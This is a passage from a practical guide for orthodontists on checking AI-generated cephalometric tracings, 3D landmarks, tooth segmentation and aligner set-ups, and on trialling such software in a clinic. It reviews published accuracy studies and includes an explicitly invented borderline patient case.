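Some patients need a second measurement by someone who can't see the points the software placed, either because a value is close to a cut-off or because the plan is hard to undo, such as extractions, surgery or letting a growing patient wait. For ANB, "close" can mean within about 1.6°, the range within which two orthodontists' single tracings usually agreed in Lee and colleagues' study.

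Re-tracing can be limited to the landmarks needed for the measurement being checked. For ANB, a colleague needs to place only N, A and B on an unmarked copy. An orthodontist who works alone can place the same points a few days later without looking at the first result.

The choice of examiner matters. Panesar and colleagues had four examiners trace 30 cephalograms by hand and then starting from CEFBOT's points, and compared 26 measurements with those of two specialists. CEFBOT alone had an average error of 1.83 (millimetres and degrees combined). The "corrected" column is calculated from the percentage improvements they report.

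| Examiner | Average error by hand | Average error, corrected software |
|---|---|---|
| Orthodontist, two years' experience | 1.57 | 1.37 |
| Second-year orthodontic resident | 1.99 | 1.61 |
| General dentist, one year's experience | 2.55 | 1.64 |
| Final-year dental student | 2.68 | 1.77 |

If the dentist re-traced an image with the software's points hidden, the second tracing would probably be worse than the one it was meant to check. Dentists with little tracing experience should therefore ask an orthodontist to do the re-tracing. Each row of the table is based on one person, and everyone had traced the same images twice by hand before using the software, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

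If the two ANB values differ by more than 1.6°, the examiners should find the landmark responsible. Otherwise, they can average the values. When two errors are independent and equally large, the error of the average has half the spread of the difference, so the average should be accurate to about ±0.8°. If the average is less than 0.8° from the cut-off, more tracing is unlikely to settle the skeletal class. Two values that agree to a tenth of a degree in every patient are suspicious, because independent tracings vary more than that.

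### Step 8. Accept, correct or discard, and sign (reasoned)

The orthodontist accepts a tracing if the points that matter are right, and corrects it if a few are wrong. If several points lie on the wrong structures, tracing by hand is safer than correcting the output. In *Reliability and accuracy of Artificial intelligence-based software for cephalometric diagnosis*, Mercier, Rossi and colleagues (2024) found that WebCeph failed on about one in 17 images, so a clinic with similar images should expect to trace about that share by hand.

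The printed angles should change after a correction. If they haven't, the report probably still contains the automatic values. The sign-off should include whether the output is automatic or corrected and the name of the person who looked at the image, not just the table.

Corrections can also affect future tracings, because Zese and colleagues collect corrected tracings from THERE's users to retrain its network. If users leave points too close to where the software put them, the next version is trained on the current version's errors.

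### What correction achieves

Correcting the landmarks removes most of the average error in SNA, SNB and ANB. The largest test of correction in Assiri and colleagues' review is Mercier and colleagues' study. In its 408 remaining images, correction reduced WebCeph's average overestimate of SNA from 1.04° to 0.06° and almost eliminated its 0.66° overestimate of ANB. In another study in the review, Zughair and colleagues (2025), specialists corrected automatic tracings of 120 patients, which reduced the average ANB error from about 1° to 0.05°.

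Individual errors shrink less. The review gives confidence intervals for the averages in Mercier and colleagues' study and in *The accuracy and reliability of WebCeph for cephalometric analysis* (2022), by Yassir, Salman and Nabbat. Multiplying the width of such an interval by the square root of the number of patients gives roughly the width of the limits of agreement. For *A comparative evaluation of concordance and speed*, by Gupta and colleagues, the limits can be calculated directly from the standard deviations. The table shows WebCeph's ANB minus the reference, with the limits in brackets.

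| Study | Images | Fully automatic | Clinician-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercier and colleagues | 408 | 0.7° (−1.8 to 3.1) | 0.0° (−1.6 to 1.6) |
| Yassir and colleagues | 50 | 1.5° (−1.0 to 3.9) | 0.0° (−1.2 to 1.2) |
| Gupta and colleagues | 40 | 1.6° (−1.2 to 4.4) | 0.6° (−2.4 to 3.5) |

In the first two studies, corrected output agreed with the reference about as well as two orthodontists agree with each other. In the third, correction reduced the average error but not the scatter. The scatter may come from the hand tracings, since both the uncorrected and corrected measurements were compared with them. The differences in SNA had a standard deviation of more than 9° both before and after correction, which is hard to believe for that angle.

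These figures probably overstate how much correction improves accuracy, because the same examiner often corrected the points and made the reference tracing. Gürler and colleagues did this, as did Raby and colleagues (2025), another study in the review. The examiner's habits then shape both tracings, so a different expert would probably disagree more with the corrected points.

Raby and colleagues also checked whether individual values stayed within 2° of the Dolphin tracing, and SNA and SNB were acceptable only after correction. Before correction, WebCeph was clearly worse than CephX, with an ICC of 0.81 for SNA compared with 0.93. After correction, the two products' ICCs were within 0.01 of each other for SNA, SNB and ANB. For these three angles, careful correction may matter more than which product the clinic buys.

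Correcting the landmarks doesn't always remove the error, even in jaw measurements. In a study by Zaheer and colleagues (2024), semi-automatic WebCeph still gave SNA and SNB values about 0.9° to 1.5° higher than hand tracing. Both angles were high by similar amounts, which suggests a remaining error at S or N, though the study had no automatic WebCeph results for comparison.

The incisors are the main weakness in automated tracings. In Mercier and colleagues' study, correction reduced the average error in the angle between the lower incisor and the N–B line only from −2.41° to −1.51°. Yassir and colleagues found larger errors in IMPA, and Meriç and Naoumova found larger errors in the slope of the lower border. These errors also remained after correction, and step 5 is intended for such cases. Yassir and colleagues conclude that clinicians should use even corrected WebCeph with "a great deal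 of caution".

Panesar and colleagues found the same weakness with other software, CEFBOT. When the examiners traced by hand, 13 of the 26 measurements were off by more than 2 mm or 2° on average. When they started from CEFBOT's points, five of those 13, including SNA, came within that limit, but FMA and four incisor angles stayed outside it. The researchers suspect that the examiners left gonion and the incisor root ends where the software had put them.

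Gürler and colleagues' 2026 results are better for IMPA. Fully automatic WebCeph averaged 99.1°, and correction lowered this to 96.8°, close to the hand-traced 96.4°. Correction also reduced the average error in the Wits appraisal from 2.5 mm to 0.4 mm, and in the angle between the lower lip and chin from 8.6° to 0.6°. Eight of the 21 averages differed from hand tracing by more than 2° or 2 mm before correction, and only one did afterward.

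Two averages, both incisor angles, were still out of range compared with the same examiner's Dolphin tracings. Correction had moved them further from the Dolphin values and closer to the hand-traced ones. A correction cannot match both references if the same experienced orthodontist gets different incisor angles by hand and in Dolphin.

### Is it worth the time?

Correcting software output takes about half as long as tracing by hand, or less, as Bagdy-Bálint and colleagues' timings show. Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is automatic cephalometric software using artificial intelligence better than orthodontist experts*, similarly recorded 153 seconds by hand and about 75 seconds with any of three programs plus correction. Koz and Uslu-Akcam report 9.10 minutes by hand and 1.25 minutes with WebCeph, but they left WebCeph's points uncorrected, so a clinic that corrects them would save less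 time.

An orthodontist might object that these timings leave out the other steps, and that checking everything properly would cancel the gain. That would be true if the clinic re-traced every image in full, because correcting the automated tracing and then doing a complete hand tracing takes longer than the hand tracing alone.

Re-tracing three points in selected patients takes much less time. At the speed of the Budapest examiners, 100 hand tracings take about 525 minutes and 100 corrections take 173 to 278. If half of the patients need three points re-traced, roughly the share of borderline cases in Mohapatra and Mohanty's test set, one minute for each of them adds 50 minutes to the correction time. The clinic still saves two to three minutes per patient compared with tracing by hand. At the speeds Ye and colleagues recorded, the saving falls to less than a minute, so an orthodontist who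 traces quickly gains little.

Most of the remaining steps add less than they seem to. An orthodontist who traces by hand also has to identify the patient, set the scale and examine the face. The definitions need checking once per product. What is left can depend on the risk:

- In every patient, the orthodontist checks the image and scale, writes the provisional note, and looks at N, A, B and the lower incisors at full magnification.
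- Other landmarks need checking only if the plan uses a measurement that depends on them. If nobody has checked the lip and nose points, the profile angles should play no part in the plan.
- A value near a cut-off, or an unexplained conflict with the clinical findings, calls for re-tracing the points involved.
- Before extractions or surgery, a second clinician should do the re-tracing if one is available.

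This approach can miss large errors. If the software reports an ANB of 9° for a patient whose true value is 4°, the patient looks like a clear case and would get the lighter check. The orthodontist should therefore check the decisive landmarks in every patient, and judge whether a value is near a cut-off only after correcting them. An orthodontist who doesn't have time for this would do better to plan without the measurements.

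### A borderline patient

The 13-year-old girl has protruding upper front teeth and an automatic ANB of 4.9°. (The findings below are as invented as she is.)

1. The name, date and erupted teeth match her records. The two outlines of her lower jaw are 1 mm apart, and her overjet is 7 mm both on the X-ray and in her mouth.
2. Her S–N distance is 70.6 mm, long enough to suggest uncorrected enlargement. But the 40 mm ruler measures 40 mm, so the scale is right and she simply has a long skull base.
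3. Her orthodontist writes: "Upper incisors tipped forward, chin slightly back. Probably mild Class II, not sure. ANB perhaps 3° to 6°. Growth appliance?"
4. At full magnification, the software's point A lies 1 mm in front of the bone, and the root end of the lower incisor is 2 mm too far back. Correcting A lowers ANB to 3.9°, which changes her from Class II to Class I by Steiner's cut-off. Correcting the root end lowers IMPA from 99° to 94°.
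5. The software draws the lower border from gonion to menton, as the clinic's norm for IMPA requires. The clinic always uses Steiner's cut-offs for ANB.
6. SNA is now 80.7° and SNB 76.8°, which gives the right ANB. The four angles also add up (119° + 122° + 94° + 25° = 360°). But her Wits appraisal is 3 mm, compared with a female average of about 0 mm, and her chin looks set back. Both suggest Class II. The orthodontist looks at N, A and B again and finds nothing to move.
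7. An ANB of 3.9° is almost on the cut-off, and waiting would use up her remaining growth. A colleague places N, A and B on an unmarked copy and gets 4.7°. The average is 4.3°, with a plausible range of 3.5° to 5.1°.
8. The orthodontist signs the tracing as corrected and records the jaw relationship as borderline.

The ANB angle doesn't settle which skeletal class she belongs to, so the decision rests on her profile, her bite and the Wits appraisal. These suggest that her lower jaw is slightly too far back. Her orthodontist offers the growth appliance, reasoning that missing her growth spurt would be worse for her than wearing an appliance for some months and turning out not to need it. Another orthodontist might reasonably choose to treat only the teeth.

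The software's original 4.9° would have led to the same offer. The correction to the incisor matters more for her plan, because growth appliances of this kind tend to tip the lower front teeth forward. At 99°, hers would have seemed to lean too far forward already, which might have led the orthodontist to avoid the appliance or discuss extractions. The corrected angle of 94° is within the normal range, with room for the teeth to tip slightly further.

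## Checking 3D models, CBCT measurements and aligner set-ups

A cephalometric tracing shows all its landmarks on one image, so an orthodontist can check it by eye. For an aligner set-up, one program joins the scanner's images into a model, another divides the model into teeth, and another moves the teeth to their planned positions. Each program treats the previous output as exact, and the finished set-up looks just as tidy when one of these steps has gone wrong.

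### Where errors arise

An intraoral scanner takes many small, overlapping pictures of the teeth, and software stitches them together by matching the overlaps. Each join can be slightly off. A single tooth fits into a few pictures, so these errors have little effect on its measured width, but the distance between the left and right molars depends on every join around the arch. If the joins at the front leave one side of the arch turned by half a degree, a molar 40 mm further back is about 0.35 mm out of place. Saliva, braces and patient movement make the matching harder. *Agreement Between Manual and Digital Mesiodistal Tooth Measurements on Digitized Plaster Models* (Brawańska, Kukla and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which scanners tended to be less accurate at the back teeth than at the front.

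The next program segments the model. Neighbouring teeth touch, so the scanner can't capture the surfaces between them, and the software has to fill in their shape. The scan doesn't show the roots either, so without an X-ray the program can only estimate a root's direction from the crown.

If the clinic has a CBCT, software can lay the scan over it by matching the crowns. A small tilt in that match is hard to see at the crowns, but the error it causes grows towards the root tips. With a tilt of 1°, a root tip 20 mm from the matched crown is off by about 0.35 mm. The bone in front of a lower incisor is often less than 1 mm thick, so this error can change whether the root appears to lie inside it.

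The set-up program then arranges the teeth to fit together geometrically. It may not account for how bone and gums will respond, and aligners often move teeth less than the set-up shows. Programs also measure movement differently. *Comparison between automated and manual digital diagnostic setups of orthodontic extraction cases* (Barbary, Elkenany and Yacout, 2026) cites research in which four programs reported significantly different movements for the same set-up.

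### Automatic landmarks in three dimensions

On a CBCT, the left and right sides of the jaw no longer overlap, but a landmark can also be misplaced from side to side. *Accuracy and reliability of automated landmark identification and cephalometric measurements* (*Angle Orthodontist*, 2025) tested the Invivo software on 76 CBCT scans. Invivo placed 31 landmarks an average of 1.99 mm from their reference positions, each of which was the average of two examiners' placements. The side-to-side error averaged 1.35 mm, nearly twice the error from front to back (0.72 mm) or up and down (0.74 mm).

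Measurements in the side view were fairly accurate. The average error, ignoring its direction, was 0.89° for eight angles and 0.93 mm for eight lengths. The two widths were less accurate, with average errors of 3.3 mm for the distance between the jaw joints and 2.7 mm for the width of the lower jaw. Including them raises the average error for lengths to 1.35 mm, the figure given in the abstract.

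The error at the joints arose because Invivo and the examiners defined condylion differently. Invivo places it on the profile line of the lower jaw, while the examiners marked the highest point of the joint, which is usually closer to the middle of the head. The software therefore consistently overestimated the distance between the joints, which could mislead an orthodontist judging whether the jaws match in width.

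Automatic landmark placement could also hide a crooked lower jaw. Invivo placed the midline landmarks of the lower jaw on the middle plane of the skull, and a program that works this way could show a chin that sits 5 mm to the left as central. Chandio and colleagues describe a test of another platform on 95 CT scans, in which 16.8% of the automatic tracings were wrong. The platform's asymmetry measurements hardly agreed with manual ones (ICC below 0.3), although the manual measurements were highly repeatable. For now, orthodontists should measure asymmetry themselves.

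Two of the Invivo study's summary figures look better than its results. In its conclusion, 87% of landmarks are within 2 mm, but in the abstract, 87% is the share with an average error below 2 mm along the axes, which is an easier test than a straight-line error below 2 mm. The share within 3 mm is 81% in the results but 95% in the discussion. The sample also excluded patients with clefts or other craniofacial anomalies, and scans with heavy scatter from dental restorations.

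Average 3D measurements can agree closely even when the measurements for individual patients differ widely. An older Korean study, *Clinical validity and precision of deep learning-based cone-beam computed tomography automatic landmarking* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), compared a program called Dentbird Studio with manual landmarking on 80 CBCT scans. The angle between the right upper and lower incisors averaged 131.18° by hand and 131.16° with the software. But the limits of agreement were 20° apart, so the two methods could differ by about 10° in either direction for one patient. For the distance between the jaw joints, the averages differed by less than half a millimetre, but the limits were 17.5 mm apart.

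The researchers concluded that the software's measurements were similar in accuracy to manual ones, since only six of the 53 averages differed significantly. That conclusion overstates the accuracy of the incisor and jaw joint measurements, but is more reasonable for ANB, which had an average error of 0.72°. Three of the six authors list the software's maker as an affiliation. The program's clearest advantage was speed. It placed 65 landmarks in 11 seconds, compared with 40 to 60 minutes by hand.

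Some clinics also scan the face. Kau, Borbely and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of the use of augmented intelligence in 3D facial landmarking*, compared automatic landmarks on 37 adult faces with those placed by a trained medical student. Of the software's landmarks, 75.1% were within 2 mm of the student's, 89.8% within 3 mm and 96.7% within 4 mm. These figures exclude three of the original 40 scans because the software couldn't process them or grossly misplaced the landmarks. If every landmark on those scans counts as a failure, about 69% are within 2 mm and 89% within 4 mm.

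The software also made the distance between the outer corners of the eyes 2.8 mm too large on average. The paper reports this difference as not significant, but a paired test using its own mean and standard deviation is clearly significant. Errors of this size matter little for a general impression of the face, but they could hide a small asymmetry or create a false one. All the participants had clinically normal faces, so the results may not apply to patients with craniofacial anomalies.

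### How well software separates the teeth

Segmentation studies usually report a Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the software's tooth and the reference tooth, divided by the sum of their volumes. A perfect match scores 1. Chandio and colleagues describe a test of commercial software on 190 CBCT scans from five systems. The software scored 0.96 to 0.97 for front teeth, and 90.1% of 879 segmented teeth needed no editing.

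That still leaves about one tooth in ten to correct. If the failures were independent, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of six front teeth needed correction. Braces multiplied the odds of needing a correction by 3.7, root fillings by 4.4 and nearby dense artefacts, such as those from metal, by 7.9. Braces would raise a 10% risk to about 29%, so a progress scan with braces on needs a closer look than the scan taken before treatment.

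Software can also get a high Dice score while missing the tip of a root. If a root is roughly a cone 13 mm long, its last 2 mm contain only 0.4% of its volume, so leaving them out would hardly lower the score. But an orthodontist needs to see the tip to judge whether it will stay in the bone.

Chandio and colleagues report a program with Dice scores of about 0.98 on intraoral scans. It made more errors when teeth were missing, partly erupted or broken down to the root. Partly erupted teeth are common in growing patients, and missing teeth are common in adults who want aligners before an implant.

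### Tooth widths on screen and in the hand

Orthodontists use tooth widths to calculate crowding and to check whether the upper and lower teeth match in size. They check the match with the Bolton ratio, which is the total width of the lower teeth as a percentage of the total width of the upper teeth. *Considerations in Using Artificial Intelligence to Simulate Orthodontic Treatment for Implant-Prosthetic Purposes* (Roșianu, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) gives norms of 91.3% ± 1.91% for twelve teeth in each jaw and 77.2% ± 1.65% for the six front teeth. A higher value means that the lower teeth are too wide for the upper ones.

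People get different tooth widths when they measure by hand and on screen. Brawańska and colleagues measured 480 teeth with a caliper on plaster models and again on digital copies of those models. The caliper widths were 0.15 mm larger on average, with limits of agreement from −0.65 to 0.95 mm. The two methods differed by more than 0.3 mm for 44.2% of the teeth, most often for first molars. The measurements didn't involve AI, so this is roughly the disagreement to expect before automatic segmentation adds its own errors. Some of the disagreement may come from the examiners, because two people used the caliper and only one of them measured on screen.

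*Validation of a digital, partly automated three-dimensional cast analysis* is more favourable, concluding that partly automated measurement is accurate, reliable and faster than measuring plaster casts with a caliper.

Tooth widths from a CBCT are less dependable. *Evaluation of Arch Dimensions and Bolton Ratio* (Al-Mashhadany, Al-Groosh and Al-Ubaydi, 2026) compared ratios from CBCT scans with ratios from intraoral scans of the same patients. The front-tooth ratio averaged 80.5% on the intraoral scans and 78.2% when CephX segmented the CBCT automatically, with an ICC of only 0.27. The first average suggests that the lower front teeth are too wide relative to the upper ones, while the second is within the normal range.

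CephX was probably not the main cause of the poor agreement, because a person who segmented the same CBCT scans by hand also agreed poorly with the intraoral scans (ICC 0.45). The scans' voxels (the small cubes that make up the image) were 0.39 mm wide, which is coarse for measuring a tooth to a few tenths of a millimetre. CephX measured distances across the upper arch much better, and its averages were within about 0.2 mm of those from the intraoral scans. The paper reports a sample of 30 patients, but its standard errors are consistent with about ten, so all these figures are less certain than they look.

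### A 0.3 mm error in twelve teeth

An error of 0.3 mm in the width of one tooth rarely matters, but over twelve teeth the total error depends on whether the individual errors go in the same direction. If the software measures every tooth as 0.3 mm too wide, the total is 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 mm too large. If each measurement is randomly 0.3 mm too wide or too narrow, most of the errors cancel. The standard deviation of the total is √12 × 0.3 ≈ 1.0 mm, so about 95% of totals will be within 2.0 mm of the true value.

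Suppose a patient's upper teeth add up to 95.0 mm and the lower teeth to 86.7 mm. The table shows how the errors change the Bolton ratio, with 95% ranges for the random case.

| Error | Upper total | Lower total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 mm | 86.7 mm | 91.3% |
| Every tooth 0.3 mm too wide | 98.6 mm | 90.3 mm | 91.6% |
| Only lower teeth 0.3 mm too wide | 95.0 mm | 90.3 mm | 95.1% |
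| Random 0.3 mm errors in both jaws | 95.0 ± 2.0 mm | 86.7 ± 2.0 mm | 91.3% ± 2.9% |

When every tooth is measured too wide, the ratio hardly changes, so a normal ratio doesn't show that the widths are right. But the crowding calculation normally compares the space in the arch with the widths of the ten teeth in front of the first molars, so it overstates crowding by 3.0 mm in each jaw, enough to change a borderline extraction decision.

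An error in only one jaw distorts the ratio most. At 95.1%, the lower teeth appear to be 3.6 mm too wide in total, and a common remedy is to file enamel from between them. The set-up will show the filed teeth fitting the upper ones perfectly, because the program draws them using the same wrong widths. But the patient's lower teeth aren't too wide, so filing them leaves gaps or a poor fit with the upper teeth, and enamel doesn't grow back. Checking only the set-up won't reveal the mistake, which happened two programs earlier.

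Random errors are less harmful but still matter. Al-Mashhadany and colleagues cite a convention that treats a difference of more than 2 percentage points as clinically significant. Random errors of 0.3 mm would produce a larger difference than this in about 18% of patients. For the front-tooth ratio, the share rises to roughly 30% because there are fewer teeth over which errors can cancel.

### Automated set-ups compared with an orthodontist's

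Barbary and colleagues tested two set-up programs on scans of 14 patients whose upper and lower front teeth stuck out. The plan was to extract four premolars and pull the front teeth back into the space, without letting the molars come forward. A researcher also made a set-up by hand for each patient, and an experienced orthodontist checked it.

| Average result | By hand | Ortho Simulation | dentOne |
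|---|---|---|---|
| Upper incisors | 8.3 mm back | 1.0 mm back | 1.3 mm back |
| Lower incisors | 7.1 mm back | 1.3 mm forward | 1.0 mm forward |
| Upper molars | no real change | 8.4 mm forward | 7.4 mm forward |
| Lower molars | no real change | 8.7 mm forward | 7.7 mm forward |
| Width between upper molars | no real change | 6.7 mm narrower | 3.9 mm narrower |
| Time | 21 minutes | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |

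The programs closed the extraction gaps almost entirely by moving the back teeth forward. A patient treated this way would lose four healthy teeth and still have prominent front teeth. In the paper's direct comparison, the difference for the upper incisors is about 6 mm, somewhat less than these averages imply, but the conclusion is the same.

The test put the programs at a disadvantage because they had only the scans, without the patient's face, roots or cephalogram, and did not account for the aim of keeping the molars still. When the researchers tried a dentOne setting meant to hold the molars, the program left the extraction gaps open. Ortho Simulation is meant to help clinicians explain treatment to patients. The manual set-up doesn't prove what treatment would achieve either. Moving incisors back by 8 mm without moving the molars is difficult, and there may not be enough bone for the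 roots.

Roșianu and colleagues found a similar problem in ten adults who needed an implant to replace a missing tooth. By default, dentOne closed the gap meant for the implant. The researchers could keep the gap only by locking the neighbouring teeth, which also prevented the program from straightening them. Ortho Simulation let them reserve the space. One orthodontist from the research team judged Ortho Simulation's set-ups closer to the intended result, which is weak evidence that it is the better program.

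### Automated treatment plans

Software can do better when it has more of the patient's records. *AI in orthodontic treatment planning* (Baxmann, Zsoldos and Kárpáti, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems that support diagnosis or planning. In one, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a separate network for each decision, using 27 findings about each patient. The networks were 94% accurate on whether to extract teeth and 93% accurate on how firmly to hold the molars in place. The set-up programs got the molar decision wrong, so their failure probably came more from missing information than from automation itself.

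These percentages measure agreement with orthodontists, who often disagree with one another. The review included no extraction model whose predictions had been linked to long-term treatment results. Agreement is highest in clear-cut cases, where an orthodontist least needs help. In one study, accuracy rose from about 84% to 97% when the researchers left out borderline patients.

The only study that Baxmann and colleagues rated at low risk of bias had less impressive results. In that study, Shimizu and colleagues (2022) used the records of 967 patients to develop a program that writes a problem list and a treatment plan. About half of the treatment steps it proposed were in the experts' plans, and it missed about half of the steps in those plans. A panel of orthodontists rated its plans about the same as those of the lowest-rated of four orthodontists. Its problem lists ranked near the middle,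 so it was better at describing problems than at planning treatment.

Chatbots did worse in a study by Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in which 34 orthodontists each planned treatment for the same complex case and then rated four anonymised plans. On average, they gave their own plans 78 out of 100, ChatGPT's 47, Copilot's 45 and Bard's 38. The orthodontists could presumably recognise their own plans, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are weak evidence of how current chatbots perform.

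### What to check before approving a set-up

Set-ups can strongly influence clinicians. *Comparing 3D Tooth Movement When Implementing the Same Virtual Setup* describes a study by Hou and colleagues in which 29 orthodontists and residents planned treatment for six patients. Seeing a digital set-up changed about 24% of the plans and made the participants more confident, but greater confidence doesn't mean the new plans were better. So, as with a cephalogram, the orthodontist should write down the aim of treatment before opening the software's set-up. The checks below follow the order in which errors arise. They are inferred from the evidence above, and no study has tested them as a procedure.

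The orthodontist compares the software's tooth widths with caliper measurements from a plaster model or the mouth. With the scatter that Brawańska and colleagues found, the average difference over four teeth is uncertain by about ±0.4 mm, so it can't reveal a systematic error of 0.3 mm. Over twelve teeth, the uncertainty falls to about ±0.2 mm. Measuring all twelve teeth in each jaw is worthwhile before filing enamel or extracting teeth to correct a size mismatch. In other patients, measuring the distance between the first molars is a quicker way to check for bad stitching or a wrong scale.

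Caliper measurements also contain errors. In *Orthodontic diagnosis and usability of the web-based e-learning application orthotrainer*, students' average errors for single teeth ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 mm, whether they measured by hand or on screen. A difference between the caliper and the model on one tooth is therefore a reason to measure that tooth again, while differences in the same direction across most of a jaw suggest a fault in the model.

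The orthodontist compares the software's segmentation with the original images. On a CBCT, this means displaying the outlines over the grey-scale slices and scrolling through each tooth from crown to root tip, in more than one direction, starting with teeth that are next to metal or have root fillings. The outline should follow the edge of the tooth without cutting off the root tip or including bone. On an intraoral scan, the orthodontist inspects the gum line, the contacts between teeth and any partly erupted teeth. The tooth numbers also need checking, because the software can mislabel the tooth next to a missing premolar.

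**Checking the bite.** The software uses a separate scan of the closed teeth to fit the upper and lower models together. If the patient bit slightly to one side, both models can be accurate and still meet in the wrong place. The orthodontist compares the overjet, midlines and tooth contacts with those in the mouth, using coloured biting paper to mark the contacts. The 13-year-old girl has an overjet of 7 mm. If her digital models showed 5 mm, the set-up would correct too little, even if the software had segmented every tooth perfectly.

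The orthodontist first has to find out whether the roots on screen come from the patient's X-ray or from a standard template. Template roots can't show whether a tooth will stay in its bone. If the roots come from a CBCT, they should line up with the grey-scale image after the software has added the scan. Pushing lower incisors forward or pulling upper incisors far back carries the most risk, because the bone there is thin.

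On a CBCT with 0.3 mm voxels, bone 0.6 mm thick is only two voxels wide and may blur into the root or the gum. The scan can therefore show a gap where there is bone, or an intact edge where there is too little bone to move the tooth safely. Without a CBCT, the orthodontist can use panoramic and side-view X-rays for root information, as Barbary and colleagues did.

**The orthodontist should question movements that a real tooth is unlikely to make.** The table of movements is more useful for this than the animation, in which 8 mm looks as easy as 1 mm. If each aligner moves a tooth by 0.25 mm, a common step, an 8 mm movement needs at least 32 aligners. The orthodontist should also ask what will hold the other teeth still, since pulling the front teeth back also pulls the molars forward. Other warning signs are a dental arch that narrows by several millimetres and a lower jaw that jumps forward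 in a single step.

Large movements of teeth that were already well placed are equally suspect. In Barbary and colleagues' study, dentOne rotated the lower premolars an average of 14° in one direction, while the manual set-up rotated them about 3° in the other.

If a movement looks wrong, the orthodontist should change the set-up or return it with a specific instruction, such as "keep the upper molars where they are". They should then reread the whole table, because holding one tooth still changes how the others move. Correcting a tooth boundary or the bite requires a new set-up, since the old one still contains the uncorrected shapes.

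## Introducing the software in a clinic, auditing it and keeping records

An orthodontist who checks one patient at a time can't tell that the software has become worse since its last update, or that a colleague has stopped correcting landmarks. Those problems only show up across many patients. To find them, a clinic has to test the software before relying on it, keep its original output and compare results at regular intervals.

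Dental Protection (2025), a British organisation that advises dentists and supports them in legal disputes, has published the AI Safer Practice Framework for practices that use AI. Its INFORMED part covers using AI with a patient, and its RECORDS part covers documenting that use. Dental Protection says in its web guide to the framework, *Artificial Intelligence*, that INFORMED reduces automation bias, but it cites no trial. The framework is a sensible list of things to consider, but it doesn't specify how many patients a clinic should test the software on or how large an error should cause concern.

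### Questions before buying

A clinic may already own more AI than it realises, because imaging programs and aligner websites often include it. *IA et responsabilité* (2026), a French legal column on orthodontics, therefore recommends listing every use of AI in the practice and checking that each medical product has the required European marking. For a new cephalometric program, the clinic should put four questions to the maker in writing:

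- What is the product authorised to do, and for which patients?
- Which version did the regulator authorise, which version did researchers test, and will the maker announce updates?
- What were the ages, conditions and ethnic backgrounds of the patients in those tests, and which X-ray machines produced the images?
- Does the program store both its original landmarks and the corrected ones, and can the clinic export them?

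Some makers answer part of this in a model card, a standard summary of a product's purpose, data, performance and limitations. A guide from the American Medical Association explains how to read one. But the information is often missing. In *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, Temple and Rowbottom ask makers of radiotherapy software to disclose more about their training data so that users can spot gaps in it.

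Authorisation doesn't show how accurate a product is. Perry, Zoukhri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolving Standard of Care in Dentistry*, explain that the usual American route, 510(k) clearance, establishes basic safety and substantial equivalence to an existing device. They cite a review which found that most cleared dental AI products lack rigorous independent accuracy studies. They also cite an average landmark error of 1.39 mm across 34 studies of automated cephalometry, below the usual 2 mm limit. A salesperson could quote that average for any product, but it doesn't show how accurate that particular product is. El Merouani-Drissi and colleagues found an average error more than twice as large for uncorrected WebCeph.

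If the program overwrites its own landmarks when someone corrects them, the clinic can't later find out what the software got wrong or how much its clinicians changed.

### A trial on 30 patients

ADA News' *What are the standards for AI use in dentistry* describes an American Dental Association technical report that stresses validating dental AI on an independent dataset. A clinic's own X-rays are independent if the maker hasn't trained the software on them.

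The clinic tests the software on the next 30 patients who need a cephalogram, without exclusions. An orthodontist traces each image on an unmarked copy before anyone opens the software's version. Tracing all 30 takes a little over two and a half hours at the Budapest examiners' speed. For each angle it uses, the clinic then subtracts the orthodontist's value from the software's and calculates the average and standard deviation of the differences. It should decide before the test what result would make it refuse the product, such as an average ANB error above 1°, because poor results are easy to excuse once the clinic has paid for the software.

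Thirty patients give only a rough idea of the limits of agreement. Bland (2004), in *How can I decide the sample size for a study of agreement*, gives a formula for the 95% uncertainty of each limit, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of patients:

uncertainty of each limit ≈ ± 1.96 × s × √(3/n)

With 30 patients and a standard deviation of 1.5°, about what Lee and colleagues found for WebCeph's ANB, the margin of error on each limit of agreement is ±0.9°. If the software reads ANB 1.0° too high on average, the limits of agreement are −1.9° and 3.9°, but the true upper limit could be anywhere from 3.0° to about 4.9°. This range is slightly optimistic. Shieh (2018), in *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman’s approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement*, criticises symmetrical approximations like this. A more exact calculation for 30 patients puts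 the true limit up to about 1.2° outside the estimated limit or 0.8° inside it.

Rare gross failures, such as a landmark on the wrong bone or an image that the program can't process, are harder to rule out. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that after n patients without a given event, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n. A clinic that sees no gross failure in 30 patients could therefore still have a failure rate of up to about 10%. WebCeph failed on about one image in 17 in Mercier and colleagues' study. At that rate, about one clinic in six would see no failure in its first 30 patients.

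The last column of the table assumes a clinic that takes five cephalograms a week.

| Patients | Uncertainty of each limit (standard deviation 1.5°) | Failure rate still possible if none seen | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±0.9° | 10% | 6 weeks |
| 100 | ±0.5° | 3% | 20 weeks |
| 300 | ±0.3° | 1% | 60 weeks |

Bland usually recommends a sample of 100 patients. A small clinic would need almost five months to see that many, and more than a year to see enough to rule out a failure rate above 1%. The manufacturer may have replaced that version of the software by then.

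A trial of 30 patients is still worth doing, because it can expose a poor product. In Lee and colleagues' test, the standard deviation of the ANB differences was about 0.9° for AudaxCeph and 1.5° for WebCeph. In samples of 30, it would usually fall between 0.6° and 1.1° for AudaxCeph and between 1.1° and 1.9° for WebCeph, so a clinic could normally tell two such products apart. But no result from 30 patients would justify using either product unchecked. Clinics that use the same version could pool their results if they agree on what counts as a gross failure.

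Temple and Rowbottom found extremely low gross failure rates when a commercial program outlined organs in the head and neck. They suggest that experts may soon no longer need to inspect every case if other quality checks are good enough. Cephalometric software might also become reliable enough to use without inspecting every case, but a single clinic can't show that it has.

Thirty consecutive patients will include few or none with a cleft, so the clinic has no local evidence for such patients. It should trace their images by hand unless the maker can supply good results for them.

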